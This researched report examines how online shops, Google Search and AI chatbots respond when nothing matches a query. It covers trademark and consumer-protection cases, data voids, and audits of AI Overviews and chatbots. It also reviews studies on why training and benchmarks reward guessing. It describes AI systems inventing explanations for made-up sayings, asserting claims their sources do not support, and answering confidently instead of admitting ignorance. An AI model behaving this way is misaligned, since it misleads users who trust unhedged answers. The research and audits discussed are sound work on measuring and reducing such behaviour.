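German courts have since dealt with similar disputes under EU-wide trademark principles, and they distinguish between a shop that has some of the brand's products and one that has none. In the leading case, *ORTLIEB* (2018), which concerned a maker of bicycle bags, the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, held that a site uses a brand's mark for its own business when it picks search results by automatically analysing customers' behaviour. But this use does not always infringe the mark. A search for "Ortlieb" on Amazon returned Ortlieb bags mixed with other brands. The law firm FGvW explains that the court did not consider this mixing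 misleading in itself, because shoppers expect an online shop to show other brands too. The case went back to the lower court to decide whether users could recognise which products might not be Ortlieb's, according to WIPR (2019).

In 2019 the same court ruled against Amazon over Google adverts that named Ortlieb but also led to other brands' products. *Ortlieb versus Amazon*, a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, says the court objected to Amazon using the brand's appeal to sell other companies' products. As in the Lush case, an advert that names a brand gives shoppers a stronger expectation of what they will see than a shop's own search page does.

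The closest German parallel to the MTM case is a dispute over the brand MAXNOMIC, in which Amazon's results contained only other companies' products. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Germany*, the court found that shoppers would not expect this and could not tell whether the products came from the brand's owner, even though the product titles named other brands. Wolters Kluwer's *Trademark violations by Amazon's internal search engine* reports similar reasoning from a German appeal court, which said that customers know Amazon sells many brands but do not expect a search for one brand to return only products from others. On this view, substitutes are most likely to mislead when the shop has nothing from the brand, which is when a notice would be most useful.

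### What trademark law leaves out

In all these cases, the law protects the brand. A shopper who wasted an hour looking for an MTM watch on Amazon could not have sued under the Lanham Act. Trademark law also does not help when the missing thing is not a brand. For example, if a shop has no 50-inch Samsung television and shows the 46-inch model instead, every product on the page is still from Samsung.

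Even a brand has no claim when a shopper is unsure only about whether a shop stocks its products. Someone who knows that Luminox and MTM are separate companies may still not know whether Amazon sells MTM watches, but they are not confused about the watches' origin.

None of the judges in these rulings criticised Overstock or Buy.com for listing competing products under a statement that nothing had matched the search. A shop that clearly labels its substitutes can therefore keep selling them with little risk of a trademark claim.

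### What consumer law adds

Consumer law protects the shopper directly. In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, an omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the missing information would affect their choices. The FTC applies this to half-truths but not to pure omissions, in which the seller says nothing that could create a false impression. A bare list of other watches is close to a pure omission, while a page that shows "10 results" under the words "mtm special ops" is closer to a half-truth.

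Shoppers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves, but many state laws let them bring similar claims. Those claims might fail in the Ninth Circuit. In the October opinion, the judges compared the MTM case to consumer deception claims and noted that the court had twice rejected such claims after looking only at the label or advert.

US rules on bait advertising are stricter about false offers. The FTC's guides define bait as an insincere offer of a product that the seller does not want to sell, made to switch the buyer to something else. Under the guides, a seller who wins the first contact by deception breaks the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. This resembles initial interest confusion, but here the law protects the buyer. In June 2015, Bea found a page on Amazon's site which said that Amazon had "a large collection of mtm special ops watch products". Amazon later removed the page.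 Deception would be much easier to prove from that page than from the search results, because the page's claim was false.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids a trader to leave out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. It also forbids misleading people about whether a product is available. *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) arose from a supermarket promotion for a laptop that a customer could not find in the shop. The EU's highest court held that the Directive covers the decision to enter a shop as well as the decision to buy. An advert that brings people to a site for a product the site does not stock could therefore break the rules even if nobody buys a substitute.

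The Directive's outright bans are narrower. Its ban on bait advertising applies to offers at a specified price, so it would not cover an advert that promised Lush soap without naming a price. Since 2022, EU rules have required shops to disclose paid placements in search results, and marketplaces to explain the main factors behind their rankings. Shoppers can learn from these disclosures why a product appears near the top, but not that the one they asked for is missing.

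The UK replaced its version of these rules with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which kept very similar tests for misleading actions and omissions. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a company has broken them and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without first going to court.

None of these laws specifically requires a search page to say "We don't have it". Under the EU and UK rules, a regulator would have to show that the average shopper needed to be told and would probably have acted differently if they had been. A shop could respond with the October opinion's argument that the list of other brands makes the absence obvious. The best evidence might come from the shop's own A/B tests. If adding a notice makes many more people leave instead of buying a substitute, that result gives the shop a commercial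 reason to drop the notice, but it is also evidence that the missing information affects what people do.

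## What does a web search engine do when the web has no good answer?

A web search engine usually shows the closest pages it can find. Since 2020 Google has told some users that nothing matches their search well, but in a large audit only about 1% of searches produced any such notice. Google now puts an AI-written summary above many of its results, and a summary can hide that no page answered the question. Chatbots that search the web refuse fewer questions than they did in 2024. In one yearly comparison they also repeated more false claims, although they got more questions right.

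### Google's notices

On April 23, 2020, Google began showing US users its first notice that a search had found nothing suitable. It read "It looks like there aren't any great matches for your search". Tucker (2020), a product director at Google, explained in *Getting to great matches in Google Search* that the message meant Google had probably not found what the user wanted. Where possible, Google added alternative searches and tips on rewording. Tucker advised people to check back later if the information was not on the web at all.

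The results still appeared below the notice, so they were labelled as substitutes. In an earlier test, Google had hidden them until the user clicked a button, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *After Testing; Google Launches Search Tips* (2020). Hiding the results makes it very hard to miss that Google found no good match, but if the notice is wrong, the user may leave without seeing a page that would have helped. A wrong notice does less harm when the results are visible. Tucker's post does not explain why Google dropped the button.

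Google later added two more notices. One, from 2021, warns that results are changing quickly, as they often do just after a news event. Search Engine Land's *Google Search notice warns searchers when results are new and possibly unreliable* gives the example of a police report video from Wales that had received only a little press coverage. The other, from 2022, is about reliability. Google's help page *Reliable results on Search* quotes it as "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search."

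That wording is very close to the 2020 notice, but the problem is different. A search for an invented saying may match no pages, while a search for a conspiracy theory may match dozens of pages that are all wrong. A user who sees only that the words match has no warning that the pages are wrong.

### How often the notices appear

In 2020 a Google spokesperson said that the first notice would appear for a "fairly small proportion of queries", according to Search Engine Land's *Google launches search tips for when the query doesn't return great matches*. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Robertson, Williams and colleagues ran 1.4 million queries through Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024 to find out how small that proportion was. The queries came from social media links to specific Google searches, so they are not a representative sample of what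 people search for.

About 1% of the queries produced a notice, and at least 98% of these notices were about poor matches. The notice about fast-changing results appeared for 2 to 10 queries per round. The reliability notice appeared for 301 queries in the first round, about 220 in the second and none in the third.

The reliability notice was also erratic. In June 2024 the researchers repeated the 301 queries 73 times, roughly every four and a half hours. The notice appeared every time for 40 queries, only sometimes for 90, and never for 166, while the other five queries returned no results. The notice never appeared when a query restricted the search to a single website, even if the site was notoriously unreliable. Someone who wanted to send people to bad information could avoid the warning by sharing a link to such a search.

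Robertson and colleagues also scored each page of results from 0 to 1 by the average reliability of the websites on it. Between 0.63% and 0.83% of the pages scored 0.5 or less, and in the first round Google put its reliability notice on only 0.45% of these low-scoring pages. Part of this gap exists because Google and the researchers differed on which pages were bad, since fewer than a fifth of the pages with the notice scored that low. But using a model trained on Google's own notices, the researchers also estimated that 58 times as many pages should have had a notice as did in the first round, and 29 times as many in the second.

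Google's low-quality content notice disappeared in August 2024. *The Quiet Disappearance of Google's Low Quality Content Advisory Banners* (Williams, 2025) reports that the researchers could not get it to appear on several computers in different US states. Many of the queries that used to trigger the notice still led to unreliable sites, so better search results do not explain the change. The researchers also found no sign that Google had merged it into the notice about poor matches.

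Google did not announce the removal or give a reason, and its help page still describes the notice. The audit ended in September 2024, so it does not show whether Google has since brought the notice back. It also provides no evidence that Google removed the notice to make money. Google may have decided that the notice was too inconsistent to keep.

### Data voids

Searches with no good answer on the web often lead to data voids, which Golebiewski and boyd (2018) define as search terms for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term, and their paper, *Data Voids*, introduced it to a wider audience.

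A data void occurs when a few pages match a search and the search engine has nothing better to rank above them. It lies between a search for a random string of letters, which returns nothing and so lets the user see that it failed, and a search for "basketball", which has millions of good pages to draw on. One of the paper's examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Most of the first page of results were automatically generated pages on topics such as weather and property. Anyone who wrote a new page about the place could probably have got it onto that first page, which matters because fewer than 3% of Bing searches led to a click through to the second.

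News events can turn a harmless void into a dangerous one. Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, also in Texas, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were trying to link the town and the gunman to the left-wing movement Antifa, knowing that few good pages would compete with theirs. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but the results page cut off the attribution and showed only "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders…".

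danah boyd later recalled, in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, that search engines at the time never told users there was too little information. Their designers built them to return "something, anything". Golebiewski and boyd did not think that removing bad pages would solve the problem, because new ones would replace them. They wanted people to publish good pages on neglected topics. That can fill a particular void, but it takes time, and a notice can help in the meantime.

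### From links to a written answer

Even without a notice, users may spot a mismatch in a list of links because they can see each page's title, its site and usually a short extract. CJR's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) notes that users who paste an exact quotation into Google or Bing will typically see either the matching words in bold or a message that there are no results.

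Google's AI Overviews, launched across the US in May 2024, summarise several pages above the links. In 2025 the news site SAN searched for "milk the thunder meaning", although no such saying exists. According to SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*, Google responded with an overview that cited an article on odd English phrases. The article did not mention "milk the thunder", but it explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk".

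This resembles query relaxation on eBay, except that eBay's shoppers see the title and photograph of every substitute. If Google had shown only a link to the article, a user could have opened it, found two other sayings and concluded that "milk the thunder" was probably not a real one. An overview puts an explanation next to the link, so the link looks like evidence for the explanation. When SAN repeated the search, Google cited entirely different sources.

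Users can still check the cited page, but fewer people click when there is an overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Xu and colleagues found that almost 30% of the websites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search.

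A written answer could make up for this by expressing doubt. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz describes an experiment that showed people trivia questions with only the opening words of a response. About 90% chose to look up the answer themselves when the opening expressed uncertainty, while nearly 90% trusted the response when it expressed certainty. An overview that began "I couldn't find this saying" would probably lead many readers to check.

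### What went wrong in 2024 and 2025

Within weeks of the launch, people were sharing screenshots of absurd overviews. Google said in a blog post that some were fake and others real. One of the real ones answered "How many rocks should I eat?", a question that practically nobody had asked before. Few serious pages address it, but a maker of geology software had republished a satirical article that did. The overview repeated the article's content and linked to it. Another overview drew on a forum post that suggested using glue to stick cheese to pizza.

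Google argued that overviews generally do not make things up, because they draw on top search results. It blamed most mistakes on misread queries, misread web pages and a lack of good information. That fits the question about rocks, where the overview accurately repeated a bad source, but not "milk the thunder", where the cited page contained no explanation.

Google said it had made more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries that should not have an overview and limits on the use of satire and forum posts. In April 2025, users found that they could still get confident explanations of sayings they had invented. Android Authority's *Here's what's going on with Google's funny explanations of made-up expressions* (2025) gives the example "an empty cat is worth a dog's ransom".

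In its reply to Android Authority, Google said that its systems look for the most relevant results in whatever limited material exists, and that they sometimes show an overview to provide "helpful context". It also said that it tries to show an overview only when its confidence that the summary will be helpful and high-quality is above a cutoff, which it keeps adjusting. Google did not reveal the cutoff, and users could not see how confident it was in any overview.

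The cutoff lets Google withhold an answer without telling people that it has no good one. Below the cutoff, people see only the ordinary results and may not realise that Google held anything back. For seven searches in 2026, Xu and colleagues found the sentence "An AI Overview is not available for this search" in the code of the results page, but Google had hidden it from the user.

### How AI Overviews behave now

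Xu and colleagues collected 55,393 trending Google searches in the US between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Overviews appeared for 7.5% of politics searches, which fits Google's stated caution about sensitive topics, but for 26.6% of health searches.

The researchers then used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compare each with the pages the overview cited. They found no support for 11.0% of the claims:

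- For 7.0%, none of the cited text addressed the claim. One overview said that Coachella tickets were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of its sources mentioned.
- For 2.7%, a source contradicted the claim. One overview had the Artemis II spacecraft orbiting the Moon, when the source said it would only loop around it.
- For 1.4%, the sources disagreed with each other.

People checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98, and both errors favored the overview. But the researchers could not read social media pages, which may have supported some of the claims in the 7.0%, and an unsupported claim can still be true. Better sources alone would probably not fix the problem, because overviews that cited more credible sites were not much more faithful to them.

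Trending searches are mostly about widely covered topics, and half of this sample was about sport. The 11.0% is therefore weak evidence about data voids, where an overview has much less source material.

The AI start-up Oumi measured accuracy instead, in a study for the New York Times. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model behind its overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Ortiz reports that the share of accurate overviews rose from 85% to 91%, so errors fell by about 40%. Google objected that Oumi had used one AI model to grade another and had taken its questions from SimpleQA, a test set with some wrong answers in its key. It also said the questions did not resemble real searches. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this last objection was "somewhat valid" but that outside tests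 were still essential.

A more basic limitation is that SimpleQA includes only questions with a single indisputable answer, so Oumi's results cannot show what Google does when there isn't one. The New York Times estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, but this assumes that every search produces an overview. If overviews appeared as rarely as in Xu and colleagues' sample, the figure would be closer to 7 million.

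Google has also removed overviews in response to outside criticism. In January 2026 it withdrew them for some medical searches, including one about the normal range for liver blood tests, after the Guardian reported that the overviews omitted factors such as age and sex (Storyboard18). Courts may add to the pressure, since a German court has held Google liable for false overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

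### Can AI search tools say they found nothing?

Most accuracy tests do not show how often a tool declines to answer. But the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, have counted refusals.

In February 2025, the Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. It used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries, and chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search found the original in the top three results. The study appeared in CJR the following month as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

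Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. In an earlier Tow Center test, in November 2024, ChatGPT gave 153 wrong or partly wrong answers out of 200 and acknowledged a problem seven times.

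Microsoft's Copilot was the exception, declining more queries than it answered. None of the publishers blocked its crawler, the program that collects web pages, so lack of access doesn't explain this. The reply "I couldn't find the article" may have been honest, but an ordinary search would have found the article. Google's Gemini also refused some queries under a company policy on political topics, so those refusals were not admissions of ignorance.

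Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, which required a subscription, gave more right answers than the free versions they were compared with. They also gave more wrong answers, mainly because they declined less often. All these tools could search the web, so access to live search does not explain the difference. The test was not typical of how people use these tools, and the Tow Center ran each query only once per tool.

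NewsGuard tests whether chatbots repeat false claims circulating in the news. According to Euronews (2025), it tests each chatbot on ten false claims, using three prompts for each claim. One prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Testing ten chatbots produces 300 responses. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025, and NewsGuard's audits for June and July 2025 provide context for the change.

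| | August 2024 | June 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 28% | 20% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Guess rate | 37% | 71% | 80% | 100% |

Between the two Augusts, refusals fell by 31 percentage points, false answers rose by 17 and correct answers rose by 14. Refusals and false answers together fell from 49% to 35%, as NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges. Whether users were better off depends on how much worse it is to believe a false claim than to get no answer. Excluding refusals, the share of the chatbots' answers that were false rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%.

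NewsGuard links the change to live web search. In 2024 many chatbots declined to answer because the event was too recent for their training data. By August 2025 they could search for such events, and in a data void they found pages by the people spreading the false claim. This explanation is plausible, but the audit cannot isolate the effect of search. The companies had also released new models, and may have changed how they train them or which topics they allow. Separating these causes would require asking the same model the same questions with search on and off.

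Perplexity's results suggest that search is not the whole explanation. Its product has always searched the web, yet its share of false answers rose. Dataconomy (2025) puts the share at zero in 2024, and AdNews' *AI false information rate nearly doubles* (2025) puts it at 46.67% in August 2025, or 14 of only 30 responses.

The rate of false answers also depends on which claims are tested. It rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year. NewsGuard attributed July's low rate partly to a lack of fast-moving news. Refusals and false answers both fell between June and July, so fewer refusals do not always bring more errors. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a false-answer rate of just over 28%.

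NewsGuard's overall failure rate counts refusals as failures, even when refusing is a good response, as it is when a prompt tries to trick a chatbot into writing propaganda. An earlier NewsGuard audit of Russian disinformation instead grouped 144 refusals with 245 corrections as responses that contained no misinformation, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*.

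### Chatbots against links in 2026

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is the most direct comparison between written answers and links. In July 2026, NPR, a US broadcaster, and NewsGuard put 30 questions about 15 false Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims to six chatbots and four search engines. Half the questions were neutral, and half were worded as if the claim were true. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the claim at all, and a page of links failed if every relevant result repeated the claim uncritically.

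The chatbots failed less often than the links and corrected about three-quarters of the claims. The AI summaries on search pages failed more often than the links. Google's summaries corrected most of the claims, but Microsoft Bing's mostly did not. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many responses counted as failures still offered useful context and links.

The chatbots' results show that a written answer can point out a false premise in a question, which a list of links cannot do. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot and Google's overview pointed out the error. In 1978, Kaplan had wanted databases to correct their users in this way.

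But admitting that nothing was found helps only if people see the admission. The researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it, and didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

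## Do training and testing teach assistants to guess?

Training and testing probably do teach assistants to guess, but the evidence is much stronger for some parts of the argument than for others. A language model first learns to imitate text, which leads it to produce plausible details it has no basis for. Developers then compare models on tests where "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer, and many of the reward models used in training give lower scores to answers that express doubt. However, researchers have tested the training stages separately in only one family of models, and there, training on preferences made the models decline to answer more often.

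### Why models invent birthdays

The main argument comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. They revised it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact.

The argument begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. As an example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn.

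A model can often spell an unfamiliar word by analogy with others, but birthdays follow no such pattern, so it can't infer one from a person's name. If the date never appeared in the training text, the model can only guess among the 365 days. The people who wrote "she was born on" generally knew the date and gave it, so a model that imitates them faithfully will also give a date, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

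A language model can sort true statements from false ones by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes statements is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts them. If a model can't tell real birthdays from fake ones, it sorts half of them wrongly, so nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

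The researchers estimate how often this happens by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If many birthdays in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others, and the share that appear once is an estimate of the chance that the next birthday someone asks about was never in the data. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The unavoidable errors are on dates the model never saw. It could in principle memorise a date it saw once, so the facts seen once serve mainly to estimate how common those errors are. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, because these appear many times in the data.

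The full lower limit on the error rate is

*s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *s* is the share of facts seen once, *m* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. With 100 million examples, no mismatch and *s* = 20%, the limit is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0, or about 18%.

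The result holds even if the training text contains no errors and many examples of "I don't know". A model that imitates such text says "I don't know" about as often as the people who wrote it did, but not necessarily when the model itself lacks the fact.

A model can avoid these errors if it stops imitating, which makes *δ* large. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that never hallucinates because it answers only a fixed list of questions and calculator problems, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Developers also keep training their models after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations, so the theorem does not explain why finished assistants still guess.

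### Why guessing never loses

The researchers look at how tests award points. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. Even random guesses at birthdays, each with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, will earn a few points over thousands of questions.

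Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *L* points and "I don't know" still earns 0. The average score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is above zero only if *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, which means *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). If we call this threshold *t*, the penalty is *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

To set the threshold at 75%, a test should deduct 0.75/0.25 = 3 points for an error. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, and the Nature version corrects it.) A model that is exactly 75% likely to be right then gains 0.75 points and loses 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 on average, so answering and abstaining are equally good. The table shows the average score from answering at other probabilities of being right.

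| Chance of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 50%) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 75%) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A test can create the same incentive by giving three-quarters of a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. Some exams for people, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, already discourage guessing in one of these ways.

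In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests of language models from four leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". These included GPQA, a set of science questions, and SWE-bench, which asks models to repair software. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

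The arithmetic is correct, but it only shows how to get the highest score. It explains why assistants guess only if developers also choose models by these scores. The researchers say scores influence the choice of data, model designs and training methods. This is plausible, but they do not measure how strong the influence is. Developers can also use a different scoring rule in their own training. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one.

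### Two models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), published alongside the first paper, uses two of the company's models to illustrate the problem. Both were tested on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Oumi later used to test Google's overviews. The last two rows of the table are derived from OpenAI's figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
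|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Guess rate | 33% | 99% |
| Score per 100 questions if an error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. Subtracting 1 point for each error reverses the order. Even the more careful model would then score below 0, which is what it would get by abstaining on every question.

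OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on this test, although the model may have done better on others.

For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. Without instructions about guessing, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess because only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower without this instruction because it abstained more often.

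These figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini tended to decline the questions it was more likely to get wrong. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions per 100, but got only about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had first declined, compared with 43% of those it had first answered.

### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which each question comes with its scoring rule. A prompt might include the rule that a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. They want to add such rules to established tests, including SWE-bench, because separate hallucination tests have less influence on which models look best.

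They disclose the penalty because the right amount of caution depends on it. An error about an elevator's capacity is more serious than a wrong guess at an obscure acronym. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model can lose points merely because its developer assumed a different one. Stating the penalty also lets the test measure whether the model adjusts its caution to match.

In February 2026 the researchers tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The scores below are averages per question.

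| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with safeguard | Score when told that errors cost 1 point | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors for every model but also reduced accuracy, because two answers sometimes disagree even when the first is right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the safeguard improved all four scores.

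The penalty was enough to produce this reversal. When the researchers charged 1 point for errors without telling the models, the safeguard also improved every score. Telling the models about the penalty also made them more careful, even without the safeguard. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

But the models still guessed too often. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

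The experiment did not train any models. It shows which methods a scoring rule would favour, but not whether new rules would lead companies to build more careful assistants. A model might also learn to abstain only when a prompt mentions penalties. The researchers acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use.

### Training on preferences

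Assistants also learn from people's opinions of their replies. Usually, people compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them, and then adjust the assistant to produce replies with higher scores. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, this optimises the assistant for whatever the raters endorse, so it may also pick up their biases. If raters tend to reject replies that express doubt, the assistant can learn to hide it.

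*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked for this bias in both people and a reward model. The researchers had an openly available reward model score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with confident wording 0.82, and replies with hedges such as "I'm not certain" −1.86.

They also examined four sets of human judgements used to train that reward model. Raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than confidently worded text. Raters also chose plain text over confidently worded text, so they seem to have disliked hedging rather than liked certainty. The effect is small, and part of it could be because the hedged replies were worse answers, since people hedge more when they know less.

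A newer study avoids this problem by changing only the wording. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of a public ranking. Each model scored answers to general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions in two forms, one beginning "The answer is" and the other beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

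The researchers argue that a good reward model should rank the four possible replies in this order:

1. a right answer without a hedge
2. a right answer with a hedge
3. a wrong answer with a hedge
4. a wrong answer without a hedge.

All five models ranked a plain wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge, reversing the intended order. Their accuracy at choosing right answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. Training an assistant on such scores would reward it for dropping the hedge, whether or not its answer was right.

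Numerical confidence has a similar effect. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached random confidence scores to replies and found that reward models favoured replies with high scores. When replies that people had rejected carried high scores, the reward models favoured them much more often.

All three studies tested openly available reward models, and leading companies may train theirs differently. The studies also tested answers with expressions of doubt added, not replies that give no answer. A rater may penalize "I think it's Port Vila" less than "I don't know", or may prefer a clear refusal to a vague guess.

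Missing hedges matter because users take an unhedged reply to be confident. In the trivia experiment Ortiz described, from *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on plain replies nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on replies that expressed certainty.

In later rounds of the experiment, relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer earned nothing, as in a test with a penalty of 1. Some participants saw five confident wrong answers early on, while others saw five hedged right ones. After that, the assistant's wording matched its accuracy. The first group made the right choice in 86% of the remaining rounds, against 98% for the second. With 25 people recruited per group, the exact gap is uncertain, but it suggests that false confidence harms people's later choices more than needless doubt does.

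### Which training stages change abstention?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) directly measured whether models abstain when a question has no definite answer. The Meta researchers tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, some contain false premises, and others concern recent events or matters of opinion. Others lack a necessary detail, such as when a user says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't give the dog's weight.

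The benchmark counts any suitable expression of doubt as abstention, including asking for the dog's weight or correcting a false premise. Another language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure is recall, which is how often the model abstained when a question called for it.

Larger models did little better. Llama 3.1's recall was 66% with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 68% with 405 billion. On most datasets, the models seldom abstained when they should have answered.

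The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released copies from each stage of training. The table shows average recall for two model sizes.

| Latest training stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 44% | 49% |
| Example conversations | 43% | 57% |
| Preferences | 53% | 67% |
| Rewards for verifiably correct answers | 51% | 66% |

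Recall rose by 10 points in both model sizes at the third stage, preference training. It should have fallen if raters' dislike of doubt dominated that training. This does not refute the findings on reward models, because Tülu's preference stage learned directly from pairs of replies without a separate reward model. But it shows that preference training can increase abstention when the data support it.

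The final stage rewards correct results on mathematics and instruction-following tasks, so it is the closest to the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Recall fell, as expected from their argument, but only by 1 or 2 points.

Training data may matter more in some cases. The smaller model's recall on questions with missing details dropped sharply when it learned from example conversations, before it received any reward for correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included too few such questions. If every example shows an assistant answering the question, the model has little chance to learn when to ask for more information.

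### Does training to reason make guessing worse?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these models with the versions developers had built them from and found that the reasoning models were worse at detecting missing information.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
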